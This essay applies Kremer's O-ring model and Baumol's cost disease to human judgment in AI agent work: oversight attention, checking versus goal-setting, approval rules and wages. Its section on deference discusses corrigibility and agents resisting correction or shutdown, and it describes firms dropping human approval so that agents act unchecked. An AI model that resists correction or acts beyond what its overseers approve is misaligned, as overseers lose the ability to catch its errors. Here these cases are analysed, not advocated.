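# Human Judgment as the Scarce Input in AI Work: O-Ring and Baumol Effects

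## Why cheap AI labor can make human judgment more valuable

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Agents have made a lot of software and office work much cheaper, but unevenly. A person still has to decide what the work is for and whether the result is good enough. Economists have studied this kind of uneven production for decades, and their models suggest that human judgment can become more valuable as the agent's work becomes cheaper.

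A software engineer maintains the billing program of a company that sells subscriptions, and customers have complained about refunds. The engineer asks an agent to fix the problem, and within ten minutes it has read the code, drafted a change, tested it and filed it for review. The agent can guess whether a customer who cancels halfway through the month should get back all of the money, half of it or none, but the answer depends on what the company promised and what it can afford. Someone also has to review the change and decide whether to let it affect real customers' money. If deciding on the refund and reviewing the change take half an hour, that time mattered little when the coding took two days, but it is most of the job now that the coding takes ten minutes.

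Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made most of those about how to do it. The agent also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. This is consistent with expertise making an agent more useful, but experts may simply bring bigger tasks.

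### Complements and substitutes

Two inputs are substitutes when one can do the other's work, as the agent's draft of the refund code can replace a junior programmer's draft. They are complements when having more of one makes the other more valuable. Good judgment about refunds complements the agent's coding because it is worth far more to a company that can get any change made in ten minutes than to one that cannot get any code written.

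Human judgment will not necessarily complement AI labor. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, assume that cognitive tools replace skill at implementation and may or may not complement judgment, depending on the tool. An agent that also set good refund policy would compete with the engineer. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect agents to increasingly take over this judgment. They think the lasting shortage will be in verifying that an AI system's output does what the company wanted.

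Economists describe how easily one input replaces another with a number, the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). Below 1, a shortage of one input holds back the whole output. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) uses σ = 1/2 to stand for strong complementarity between people and technology, and σ = 5 for easy substitution. A small calculation shows how much depends on the choice. Let H be the amount of human judgment, A the amount of agent work and Y the output, and give the two inputs equal weight in the standard formula:

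$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}H^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}A^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

Now hold H at 1 and raise A from 1 to 100.

| | Output | What a little more judgment adds, per unit | Judgment's share of output, if each input earns what it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start (A = 1, either σ) | 1.0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| A = 100, σ = 1/2 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 99% |
| A = 100, σ = 5 | 43.4 | 1.06 | 2% |

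When σ is 1/2, a hundred times as much agent work almost doubles output, but no amount of additional agent work can fully double it. When σ is 5, the same increase raises output 43-fold. Judgment becomes about four times as valuable in the first case and about twice as valuable in the second, so a rise in its value does not by itself prove that human judgment is what limits output. A better test is to double judgment too, which nearly doubles output again when σ is 1/2 but adds only about 2% when σ is 5.

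The refund job probably contains some of each. An automated test can replace much of the engineer's checking, but it is harder to see what would replace a decision about what the company owes its customers.

### The price of attention

The price of attention is the value of one more hour of an overseer's time, where an overseer is anyone who directs, checks or approves the work of AI systems. Suppose the billing company's agents file ten changes an hour and the engineer can judge four. Adding another agent would only lengthen the queue, while another hour of the engineer's time would put four more changes into use. The price of attention is then the value of those four changes.

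The higher value of human judgment may partly show up in wages, but pay is an unreliable measure of it. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans points out that better automation can raise the value of the labor a firm keeps. Once full automation looks credible, though, the effect on wages is harder to predict, because the worker contributes more but the firm also has a better alternative to employing that worker. An hour of an engineer's work could become five times as valuable, and the engineer's salary might still hardly change.

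Scarce human judgment can also delay work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied their own company in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* and called human attention "the bottleneck for agent output." Agents waiting for a person accounted for 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions there, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. That figure doesn't measure what the delays cost the company. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, noticed that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent may cost next to nothing, but a refund fix that sits in a queue for a week loses the company customers, and the price of scarce judgment should include that loss.

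Overseers also give up other work to supervise agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes users who must pursue their own goal while granting the agent permissions, judging its accuracy and thinking ahead about consequences. An engineer who spends the afternoon on approvals can't use that time to find out why customers cancel, and company accounts don't record the work that was lost.

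### The rocket seal and the string quartet

In January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard. The cause was the failure, on a cold morning, of an O-ring, a seal in one of the booster rockets. The shuttle had thousands of other components, but however good they were, they could not save it once the seal failed. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models production in the same way, with one bad step ruining the whole product. Software can fail like this when flawless code implements the wrong refund policy.

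In a 1966 book quoted in New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)*, the economists William Baumol and William Bowen observed that a 45-minute Schubert quartet takes about three hours of human work, and that nobody has managed to cut this by much. Factories, however, need less and less labor for each car. As factory wages rise with productivity, concert halls must raise pay too or lose their musicians, so a concert becomes more expensive relative to a car even though the playing has not changed. This is the Baumol effect, which Baumol's *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967) turned into a model of a whole economy.

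The billing engineer could become more expensive because of Kremer's effect, which concerns quality within one product, or Baumol's, which concerns relative costs across an economy. In Kremer's case, a careless review wastes all the agent's good work on the change, regardless of what anyone earns elsewhere. In Baumol's case, other employers whose business has grown with AI may bid for the same engineers, and the billing company would have to match their offers even if its own review were a formality.

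### Three responses to an expensive human step

Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, said in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) that Claude struggles most with the most complex tasks people give it, which makes human oversight and direction "that much more valuable." Axios added that the need for people could become a bottleneck or a "force multiplier." The outcome depends partly on how firms respond, and a firm with an expensive human step has three options.

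A firm can also remove the human step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that the agent no longer waits by default for a person to approve each action, and cited higher output as one benefit. The Decoder reported that users also give Claude Code more freedom as they gain experience with it. Firms may also want to automate the rest of a job once most of it is automated. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* argues that adopting AI is costly for an organization, so a firm has more reason to adopt it when it can automate a whole job, and jobs with few tasks are the easiest to automate completely. By that logic, an engineer whose work has shrunk to two steps is more valuable but also more exposed to automation.

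Better summaries could let each hour of human review cover more work, and so could agents that identify urgent questions. The possible reduction in reviewing looks large. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work and 29.6% of the second's. The second system therefore needs about a quarter less review, which a buyer looking only at accuracy would miss.

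An organization can also get more human judgment by hiring and training more overseers, but this is slow. Catalini and colleagues worry that it may also get harder, because people have usually learned to judge work by first doing the routine version of it, and agents take over that routine work.

A firm can mix these, and the models have to specify what determines the mix. When the price of attention rises, all three motives get stronger. We therefore can't predict from the scarcity of human judgment alone whether a process will use more or less of it.

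### Why deference is expensive

The choice matters most for AI systems that people want to be able to correct. An AI system defers when it waits for, asks for or accepts a human decision before or while it acts. Deference is close to what AI safety researchers call corrigibility. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) credits Soares and colleagues with defining a corrigible agent as one that cooperates when people intervene to correct it, including by shutting it down or changing its goals, even though it has incentives to resist.

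Deference uses up human attention, which is becoming more valuable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. That was practical when agents did little. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people cannot approve every action as chains of actions grow longer. It recommends human decisions at selected points, depending on how risky and reversible an action is, with looser requirements for agents that have proved reliable.

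Any such scheme needs a rule for when to ask. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes the rule as a balance between the cost of interrupting someone and the risk of acting alone. Suppose the refund agent is about to do something with a 1% chance of causing a $1,000 error, an expected loss of $10, and a five-minute question to the engineer would prevent the error. If the engineer's attention is worth $60 an hour, the question costs $5 and the agent should ask. If it is worth $600 an hour, the question costs $50 and the agent should go ahead, even though the risk is the same.

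That calculation also assumes the firm bears the whole $1,000. If customers bear most of it, the firm will stop asking sooner than it should. Catalini and colleagues warn that, for this reason, deploying unverified agents can be rational for each firm while the risk accumulates for everyone else.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) gives a more hopeful result. In its model, the agent chooses at each moment whether to act or ask, the person chooses whether to trust or oversee, and interaction carries an explicit penalty. Under certain conditions, extra autonomy that benefits the agent cannot harm the person. This result depends mostly on those conditions, which tie both parties' gains to one shared function. An overseer's job is largely to find out whether a real agent meets them.

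A firm that stops requiring its AI agent to ask for approval has not necessarily built an agent that resists correction. The agent might still stop as soon as someone tells it to, and its willingness to stop takes no human attention. But someone has to notice that a correction is needed, and that does take attention. These economic arguments describe pressure on the firm rather than on the agent, so an agent that would accept correction can still go uncorrected because the firm decided nobody had time to check its work.

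### What models, experiments and company records can show

Economic models show what follows from assumptions. In the table above, the same formula gives judgment 99% or 2% of output depending on σ, and only measurement could show which σ fits the refund job. Baumol openly did not try to document the illustrative examples in his 1967 article, and he thought the main justification for a model of a whole economy should be the insight it gives into things people observe.

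Researchers can study how overseers behave in experiments by planting errors in an agent's work, varying the workload or the pay, and counting the errors people catch. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes one such behavior, anchoring, in which people agree more readily with an AI system's decision when they see it before forming their own. Such a finding is directly relevant to how much a review is worth, but it cannot show whether a firm that learned of it would redesign the review or drop it.

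Company records show what happened when real money was at stake, but only in a few unusual places. Anthropic builds the agents it studies and has an interest in how useful they look. For *Working with AI* (2026), its economists also interviewed people at 58 other companies, who described few layoffs, reduced hiring and much reorganizing. All 58 companies use Claude, so the interviews offer no comparison with firms that don't. Payroll data, the easiest records to get, can miss the change altogether, because a job can change while its hours and wage stay the same. In Gans's example, an engineer uses AI to get through documentation and routine debugging faster, then spends the extra time on a tool the engineer enjoys refining.

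## Theory: models in which one weak step spoils the product

Kremer's O-ring model, in which one bad step ruins the product, gives a simple reason to expect human judgment to gain value as machines improve. But the model fits some parts of an overseer's work much better than others.

### Why good work is worth more next to good work

Kremer measures a worker's skill at a task by q, the share of the product's full value that survives, on average, when that worker does the task. A q of 0.95 could describe someone who does the task perfectly 95% of the time and ruins the product the other 5%. It could also describe someone whose work always leaves the product slightly flawed and worth 95% of its full price. If we leave out capital, a product with n tasks has the value

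$$Y = nB \, q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n$$

where B is output per worker when every task goes perfectly. Kremer assumes that one worker's mistakes are independent of another's, and that a firm can't make up for poor quality with quantity. Two mediocre chefs do not add up to a good one.

n is the number of places where something can go wrong, which depends partly on how finely one divides the work. In Kremer's example, one can treat a waiter's job either as a single task with a quality of 0.97 or as three tasks (taking orders, bringing the food and handling payment), each with a quality of about 0.99.

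Because the qualities multiply, the value of improving one depends on all the others. Suppose a refund change has only two steps, policy and code. Raising the quality of the policy from 0.6 to 0.7 adds 0.05 to output if the code's quality is 0.5, and 0.09 if it is 0.9. In general, improving one task adds nB times the product of the other qualities per unit of improvement, so the gain rises and falls with them. If everyone in an economy became half as good at two tasks, such as machine maintenance and accounting, Kremer calculates that output would fall by 75%. The gain from improving any other task would fall by the same percentage.

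This is also why the best workers end up together. Suppose two companies each need one person to set refund policy and one to write the code, and each job has one candidate with a q of 0.9 and one with a q of 0.6. If the two better candidates join the same company, total output is 0.81 + 0.36 = 1.17. If they join different companies, it is 0.54 + 0.54 = 1.08. The company with the better programmer gains more from hiring the better policymaker, so it will outbid the other company. Kremer illustrates this with musicians who performed together, such as Charlie Parker and Dizzy Gillespie, or Donny and Marie Osmond.

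In the model, small differences in skill become large differences in pay. With ten tasks, a team whose members all have a q of 0.95 preserves 60% of the product's value, while a team at 0.99 preserves 90%, and its members earn about 50% more. Kremer thinks this helps explain why secretaries at investment banks earn more than secretaries at retail banks, though he accepts that each pattern he cites could have other causes.

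AI agents change the prediction about matching. A company that hires Charlie Parker keeps other companies from hiring him, but nearly all companies can rent the best coding agents at the same time. The best policymakers therefore have less reason to gather at the companies that use those agents. The multiplication still applies, so a better agent should make good policy more valuable at every company that uses it.

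### When machines take over some of the steps

The economist David Autor wrote in 2015 that when machines make some steps more reliable, cheaper or faster, the steps people still do become more valuable (quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work*, 2022). *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds to Kremer's model a worker who does several of the tasks and has limited hours.

The essay *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* goes through the model in a simple form. A worker has h hours to divide among n tasks, and each hour adds an amount a to the quality of the task it goes to. An even split gives every task a quality of ah/n. The firm can also rent a machine that does one task at a fixed quality θ (theta), for a price r. If machines take over k of the tasks, the worker spreads the same h hours over the other n − k, and output becomes

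$$Y_k = \theta^{k}\left(\frac{ah}{n-k}\right)^{n-k}$$

Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism: the worker does fewer things and does each of them better. A machine can therefore raise output even if it is worse at its task than the worker was. Comparing the formula with the case of no machines shows that output rises when

$$\frac{\theta}{ah/n} > \left(\frac{n-k}{n}\right)^{(n-k)/k}$$

The left side is the machine's quality relative to the worker's original quality. With ten tasks and one machine, the right side is 0.39, so a machine 39% as good as the worker is good enough. The threshold rises to 50% with five machines and 77% with nine. If a machine takes the last task too, it has to match the worker's original quality.

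These figures assume, generously, that doubling the time spent on a task always doubles its quality. Someone who has already thought about a refund policy for a day won't make it twice as good by thinking for another. But the effect remains when quality is capped. If the worker starts at 0.95 on all ten tasks and the maximum is 1, the first machine needs a quality of about 0.60 instead of 0.37, which is still far below the worker's.

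Suppose the billing engineer has three tasks (setting the policy, writing the change and testing it), and the quality of each task equals the share of the day spent on it. A perfect day's output sells for $10,000. A machine does a task at a quality of 0.9 and rents for $2,000 a day.

| Tasks that machines do | Quality of the output | Revenue | Rent | Left for pay and profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
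| None | 0.037 | $370 | $0 | $370 |
| One | 0.225 | $2,250 | $2,000 | $250 |
| Two | 0.81 | $8,100 | $4,000 | $4,100 |
| All three | 0.729 | $7,290 | $6,000 | $1,290 |

One machine leaves the company worse off than none, but two leave it much better off. A manager who tried automating one task at a time would send the first machine back and never find out that two are profitable. This is what Gans and Goldfarb mean when they say that firms may have to adopt automation in bundles. The same effect makes adoption sudden. If machine quality rises smoothly from zero, the company in this example rents no machines until quality reaches 0.66, then rents two at once.

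*Workflows and Automation* gives a different reason for the same pattern. Doing one task often makes people better at related ones, so they keep doing some tasks a machine could do because those tasks help them with the ones it can't. An engineer might keep writing some code by hand to stay good at judging code. Automating the first few tasks in such a group therefore changes little, and the gain comes when machines take over the rest.

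The table also shows how labor income can rise under partial automation. With no machines, the company can't pay the engineer more than $370 a day without losing money. With two, it has $4,100 left before paying the engineer. It could instead fire the engineer, rent a third machine and keep $1,290, so it would pay the engineer at most the difference, $2,810. How close the engineer's pay gets to that depends on how many other people could do the job.

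Gans cautions that wages become harder to predict once full automation is credible, and the same example shows why. If machine quality rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the engineer's day produces $9,801 of revenue instead of $8,100. But a third machine could now do the engineer's work almost as well, so the most the company would pay the engineer falls from $2,810 to $2,098. With perfect machines, the limit would be $2,000, the rent on one more machine. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a similar result for a whole economy in which computers can do all valuable work. Wages there settle at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work.

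A commenter on *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* described the prospect for office workers as "more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not."

Employment is a separate question from pay. In the essay's example, ten workers who each make one calculator a day learn to make ten. If customers still want about ten calculators a day, nine of the workers lose their jobs. If lower prices bring in enough new customers, the firm hires more workers. Gans and Goldfarb argue more narrowly that the usual indices of exposure to AI, which add up the tasks that machines can do, overstate job losses when the tasks are complements. Such an index would rate the engineer with two machines as two-thirds automated, even though the engineer is worth the most at that point.

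### Where the freed time goes

The focus mechanism requires people to put the time they save into their remaining tasks. Gong and Png (2023), in *Automation Enables Specialization*, tested something close to this in four Singapore supermarkets where some checkouts had payment machines. Cashiers rotated between these and ordinary checkouts. They scanned items more than 10% faster when they didn't have to handle payment, and the cashiers who were slowest at ordinary checkouts improved the most.

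This is good evidence that people do one task better when a machine does another for them. The experiment could not separate the effect of automation from that of specialization, because no store had one person scanning while another took payment. It also measured speed, and the result for scanning groceries may not apply to deciding what a company owes its customers.

The history of weaving gives less reason to hope that freed time will go into greater care. In American cotton mills of the nineteenth century, machines took over one task after another, but weavers still had to refill bobbins, straighten the edges of the cloth and repair broken threads. *The Remainder Effect* (Bessen, Denk and Meng, 2022) reports that the labor needed to make a yard of cloth fell by 98% over the century, and attributes about a quarter of the fall to better work by the weavers. Weavers' skill became more important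 and their real pay rose substantially, but the mills gave each weaver more looms instead of letting them tend the same looms more carefully.

Employers of software engineers can do the same with agents. This may be the right choice for the firm, and it can still raise the value of the engineer's skill, as it did for the weavers. But it doesn't produce the quality improvement expected from the focus mechanism.

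Bessen and colleagues also studied modern job advertisements. After firms invested heavily in their own software, as indicated by a burst of developer hiring, they asked for more skills of every kind and offered higher pay to most groups of workers. The advertisements show offered pay rather than actual wages, and most of the software was much less capable than an AI agent, but the direction of the changes fits the model.

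Workers also have some say over how they spend their time. *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation* (Gans, 2026) models jobs in which people like some tasks more than others. An hourly contract can set a minimum of paid time for each task, but it can't stop someone from spending extra time on a favorite. The firm then has another reason to automate the enjoyable task, because doing so keeps workers from spending too long on it. The focus mechanism poorly describes an engineer who loves tinkering with code and finds refund policy dull.

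### How much more the human step can be worth

Most agent work has many more than three steps. Suppose a product takes ten, nine by machine and one by a person. If each machine step has a quality of 0.90, the nine together preserve 0.90⁹ = 0.39 of the product's value. If each improves to 0.99, they preserve 0.91. A one-point improvement in the human step, say from 0.80 to 0.81, adds 0.39 points to the quality of the whole product in the first case and 0.91 in the second. Better machine steps therefore make the same improvement in human work worth about 2.4 times as much.

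Most of that gain can happen only once, though. Improving the machine steps from 0.99 to perfect would raise the value of the human step by only another 9%. Once the machine steps are nearly perfect, that value can keep growing only if the firm makes more products or more valuable ones.

Higher volume raises the value of some human work much more than that of other work. The billing engineer sets the refund policy once, and the agents apply it to every customer, so a company with ten times as many customers gains ten times as much from a better policy. A person who inspects refunds one at a time affects only the refunds they inspect, however many customers the company has. Kremer builds on earlier models of management with this scale effect, in which the most skilled managers direct the most people.

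### Setting the goal and checking the work

Setting the goal is an essential step, which means that without it the output is worth nothing, however well the other steps go. If the policy is wrong, better code only applies the wrong policy more reliably. As in Kremer's model, the qualities of the steps multiply, so a good policy is worth more when better agents carry it out.

The O-ring result applies best to goals that a company can't cheaply test and reverse. Cheap agents may also make a bad goal cheaper to correct, since the company could build three refund policies, try each on a few hundred customers and keep the best. It would then be substituting quantity for quality, which Kremer assumes can't be done. I think this works for the color of a button but less well for refunds, because some of the harm from a bad refund policy appears months later, when customers leave without saying why.

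A checking step catches errors made elsewhere, and its value moves the other way. Let q be the agent's chance of getting an item right, g the quality of the goal, and c the share of the agent's errors that a checker catches and has fixed. The goal multiplies the agent's work, and the check fills in where it fails:

$$\text{with a goal: } g\,q \qquad\qquad \text{with a check: } q + c\,(1-q)$$

A little more g adds q, which grows as the agent improves. A little more c adds 1 − q, which shrinks. Suppose an item is worth $1,000 if it is right and nothing if it is wrong:

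| | Agent wrong 10% of the time | Agent wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Value per item of a one-point improvement in the goal | $9.00 | $9.90 |
| Value per item of a check that catches 80% of errors | $80 | $8 |

The checker in the right-hand column is just as skilled and works just as hard, but there is a tenth as much to find.

Kremer knew his result didn't cover this case. He gives the example of two pilots, one of whom serves as a backup for the other. The better the first pilot is, the less the second one's skill matters, so it is best to pair the strongest people with the weakest. With the same candidates as before, two at 0.9 and two at 0.6, pairing like with like gives the two planes success rates of 0.99 and 0.84. Mixing them gives both planes 0.96, which is a higher total.

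One person can both inspect a product and do part of the work on it. In Kremer's account of Rembrandt's workshop, assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and if the result was acceptable, Rembrandt painted the face and hands. Better assistants made his inspection less useful, since he had less to reject, but made his own painting more valuable, because a botched face would spoil a better picture.

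Checkers can also reject good work, and that mistake does follow O-ring logic. If a checker wrongly throws out 1% of correct items, the loss is $9 an item when the agent is right 90% of the time and $9.90 when it is right 99% of the time. In the second case the check saves only $8 an item, so the company would be better off without it even if the checker worked for free. In practice a wrongly rejected change is usually delayed rather than lost, which reduces the damage.

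Higher stakes can restore the value of checking. If the company trusts its more reliable agent with $10,000 items, each check is worth $80 again. Higher volume alone does not raise the value of an hour of checking. Ten times as many items restore the total value of checking, but they take ten times as long to check. At four items an hour, the checker's time was worth $320 an hour with the old agent and is worth $32 with the new one, regardless of volume. All of this assumes that the checker still catches 80% of errors when errors are rare, and maintaining that rate takes effort and money.

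### Longer tasks bring the errors back

As agents become more reliable, people give them longer tasks, which have more steps that can go wrong. If a single bad step ruins the task, an agent that succeeds at 99.9% of steps fails 9.5% of the time on a task of 100 steps and 63% of the time on a task of 1,000. If a failure loses $1,000, a check that catches 80% of failures is worth $76 on the shorter task and $506 on the longer one.

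Longer tasks can cancel out gains in reliability. An agent with 99% success per step fails on about 9.6% of ten-step tasks. If its failure rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1% and its users make the tasks ten times as long, it still fails on about 9.5% of them, and checking each finished task is about as useful as before.

Canale (2026), in *The Last Human Gate*, measured how errors accumulate over a chain of AI reviews. He invented 300 company projects and had three AI models take each one through an average of between five and six successive reviews, on matters such as security, contracts and readiness for launch. The models got 95%, 83% and 74% of individual reviews right, but got every review right in only 77%, 42% and 25% of projects, respectively.

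Independent errors would have produced roughly 75%, 35% and 18%, so the weaker models did somewhat better than multiplication predicts. Their errors probably clustered in the harder projects, leaving more of the others error-free. The 63% failure rate for a thousand steps is likely too high for the same reason, and because agents can catch and fix some of their own mistakes. Still, these were synthetic projects with neatly structured facts, and even the best model failed on almost a quarter of them.

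Whether longer tasks raise the value of an hour of checking depends on how long the check takes. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a person can check a chain of AI steps by looking at the finished product. If that holds for a thousand-step task, the hour becomes much more valuable. If the person has to retrace the steps, a task that is ten times as long takes ten times as long to check, and the $506 check is worth less per hour than the $76 one.

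### Approval that a rule makes essential

Many companies don't let an agent's change go live until a person has approved it. An unapproved change then earns nothing, so approval is essential even if the reviewer rarely finds anything wrong. If the agent errs 1% of the time, an engineer who approves four $1,000 changes an hour releases nearly $4,000 of value and catches errors worth $32.

If the engineer's time is expensive because good judgment about refunds is rare, the company needs more or better judgment. If it is expensive because of the approval rule, the company can avoid the expense by dropping the rule, at a cost of $8 a change. That is worthwhile if the estimated error rate is right. But if the agent is wrong 10% of the time, dropping the rule costs $80 a change, and the company will have stopped the reviews that would have revealed its mistake.

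Canale treats authority as a separate requirement from accuracy, so even a system that reviews a contract perfectly needs a valid mandate before it can commit the company to anything. Where a law or a customer's contract requires a human signature, the company cannot drop that approval no matter how good the agent is, but the skill of the person signing may add very little.

The O-ring result therefore applies to people who decide what agents should do, as long as agents can't do this equally well, and to people whose consent the work legally requires. It does not apply to people who look for agents' mistakes, whose work keeps its value only where tasks get longer, stakes get higher or the agents turn out to be less reliable than the company believed.

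## Theory: models in which the slowest input becomes the most expensive

Kremer's model explains why good judgment gains value next to good agents, but it doesn't cover change over time. Agents write code faster every year, while the billing engineer reads a contract about as fast as a decade ago. Baumol's model shows how this kind of difference makes the engineer's time more expensive relative to the agents' work.

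### Baumol's two sectors

Baumol divides the economy into a slow sector, where an hour of work always produces the same amount, and a fast sector, where it produces more each year. Suppose reviewing is slow work and manufacturing is fast work. If L is the hours worked in each sector and productivity in the fast sector grows at a rate r, their outputs are

$$Y_{slow} = a\,L_{slow} \qquad\qquad Y_{fast} = b\,e^{rt}\,L_{fast}$$

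Workers can move between the sectors, so both have to pay the same wage, w. The labor cost of one unit is the wage divided by what an hour produces:

$$c_{slow} = \frac{w}{a} \qquad c_{fast} = \frac{w}{b\,e^{rt}} \qquad \frac{c_{slow}}{c_{fast}} = \frac{b}{a}\,e^{rt}$$

The wage cancels out of the ratio, so the relative cost of slow work rises at the rate r. If the slow sector also improves a little, the relative cost rises at the difference between the two growth rates. With a difference of 3% a year, it doubles in about 23 years, even though the reviewers work as well as before.

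Baumol also asked what happens if people keep buying the two kinds of output in the same proportions. Suppose a company's software takes as many hours to review as to write. If writing becomes ten times as fast and every program still gets the same review, reviewing takes 91% of the total hours. If writing becomes a hundred times as fast, reviewing takes 99%. If a whole economy behaves this way, workers move into the slow sector, and growth falls toward the rate at which that sector improves.

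Customers may instead buy less as the price rises. Baumol expected some slow trades to shrink or disappear for this reason. A company that reviews a smaller share of its agents' changes is likewise buying less human review.

### What if pay falls elsewhere?

The relative cost of a review rises whatever happens to wages, because the other output gets cheaper. But an hour of review costs more in dollars only if the wage w rises. Baumol assumed it would rise with productivity in the fast sector. That was reasonable for car factories, which still needed workers and got more out of each one.

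AI agents could raise productivity in the fast sector without raising pay there. Suppose programmers at other companies earn $80 an hour. If agents make those programmers more productive and their employers raise pay to $120, the billing company has to match that to hire reviewers. But if agents replace the programmers, and their next-best job pays $50, the billing company can hire them as reviewers for little more than $50. The cost of an overseer then falls because people who have lost other work compete for the job.

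That competition only lowers the cost of work that the newcomers can do. Suppose 100 companies each need someone who can tell whether a refund policy will hold up in court, and only 60 people can. The companies will bid up the pay of those 60 people until 40 companies drop out, so the pay depends on what a company loses by going without and has little to do with wages in other jobs. If 500 people had the skill, they would earn about what they could get elsewhere.

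This scarcity premium can grow even while the Baumol effect reverses. Routine approvals would get cheaper while good judgment got more expensive, and payroll data that group all overseers together might show no change. Training more people in a skill shrinks its scarcity premium but does not stop the Baumol effect. Rising factory wages would have raised the cost of a concert even if more musicians had been trained.

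### One unit of attention and more and more machines

The Baumol effect can raise the cost of a review that is worth nothing. To find out what attention is worth, we need to know how output responds to it, which brings back the elasticity of substitution, σ. With equal weights and σ = 1/2, the standard formula reduces to the harmonic mean of human attention H and machine input A:

$$Y = \frac{2}{1/H + 1/A} = \frac{2HA}{H+A}$$

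A little more attention adds 2A²/(H + A)² to output per unit. If each input earns what it adds, attention's share of income is A/(H + A). Here is what happens with one unit of attention:

| Machine input | Output | Value of a little more attention, per unit | Value of a little more machine input, per unit | Attention's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.65 | 0.017 | 91% |
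| 100 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 0.0002 | 99% |

The shares match the working hours in the software company above, and they arise for the same reason. If each program takes one day to write and one to review, writing ten times as fast cuts the total from 2 days to 1.1. Output rises 1.82-fold, and reviewing takes 91% of the time.

The first tenfold increase in machine input raises output by 82%, and the second by only 9%. Attention can't become more than four times as valuable as at the start, because output can't exceed 2 and the return to attention can't exceed total output.

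With other elasticities, a hundred units of machine input and one of attention give:

| σ | Output | Value of a little more attention, per unit | Attention's share of income | Output with no attention at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.35 | almost 100% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 99% | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 30.25 | 2.75 | 9% | 25 |

A tighter bottleneck gives attention a larger share of income but makes each hour of it less valuable, because it also limits the output to be shared. Of these four cases, attention gains most when σ is 1, because its share stays at half while income keeps growing.

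The last column matters more to a company that is considering doing without overseers. When σ is 1 or less, the company would produce nothing without their attention. When σ is 2, it would lose only 17% of its output, even though an hour of attention is worth more than when σ is 1/2. A company can therefore do without an overseer even when the overseer is very valuable.

Equal weights also understate how far the value of a small human step can rise. If the step starts out as a share h of total cost and machine input grows without limit, the step can become up to

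$$\left(\frac{1}{h}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

times as valuable. With σ = 1/2, a step that starts at half of the cost can become 4 times as valuable, and one that starts at a tenth can become 100 times as valuable. In the second case output rises tenfold and the human share of it goes from 10% to 100%. That assumes the company can sell ten times as much at the same price, which a subscription business with a fixed number of customers probably can't.

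### What American growth suggests about weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies this reasoning to the whole American economy. It builds on a bottleneck model from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones. Either people or machines can do each task, and a company uses whichever is cheaper. But the tasks themselves are complements, so the scarcest one, the weak link, limits total output.

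Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, citing a review of many studies of how easily capital replaces labor that favors this value. Most such estimates are below 1. They treat these estimates as upper limits on σ, because the estimates also reflect companies handing whole tasks over to machines. They also point out that the share of income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If σ is below 1, an input that becomes much more abundant should earn a smaller share of income, as computers have. None of this evidence measures σ between an engineer's review and an agent's code, which could be quite different.

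Their historical estimates are of total factor productivity growth, the growth in output that more labor and capital can't explain. They find that machines in the private business sector have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. Better machines raised productivity mainly because companies kept automating new tasks. If companies had stopped doing so in 1950, but machines had kept improving at the old tasks, at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost.

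The 87% figure is uncertain because Jones and Tonetti had no record of which tasks companies had automated and when. They asked ChatGPT to estimate this, a step they call "heroic". If tasks moved to machines at half the rate ChatGPT reported, the estimated lead of machines over people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Six weeks before this version of the paper, the Markus' Academy summary of their talk, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), put automation's contribution to past growth at around half.

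Their simplest result needs no history. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of total cost, and nothing else changes. Output then grows by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

Software is about 2% of GDP, so infinite software would raise GDP by about 2% if σ is 1/2 and by about 0.9% if σ is 0.3. Infinite productivity at all the work people do on computers, which Jones and Tonetti assume is a third of GDP, would raise GDP by 50% if σ is 1/2 and by less than 20% if σ is 0.3.

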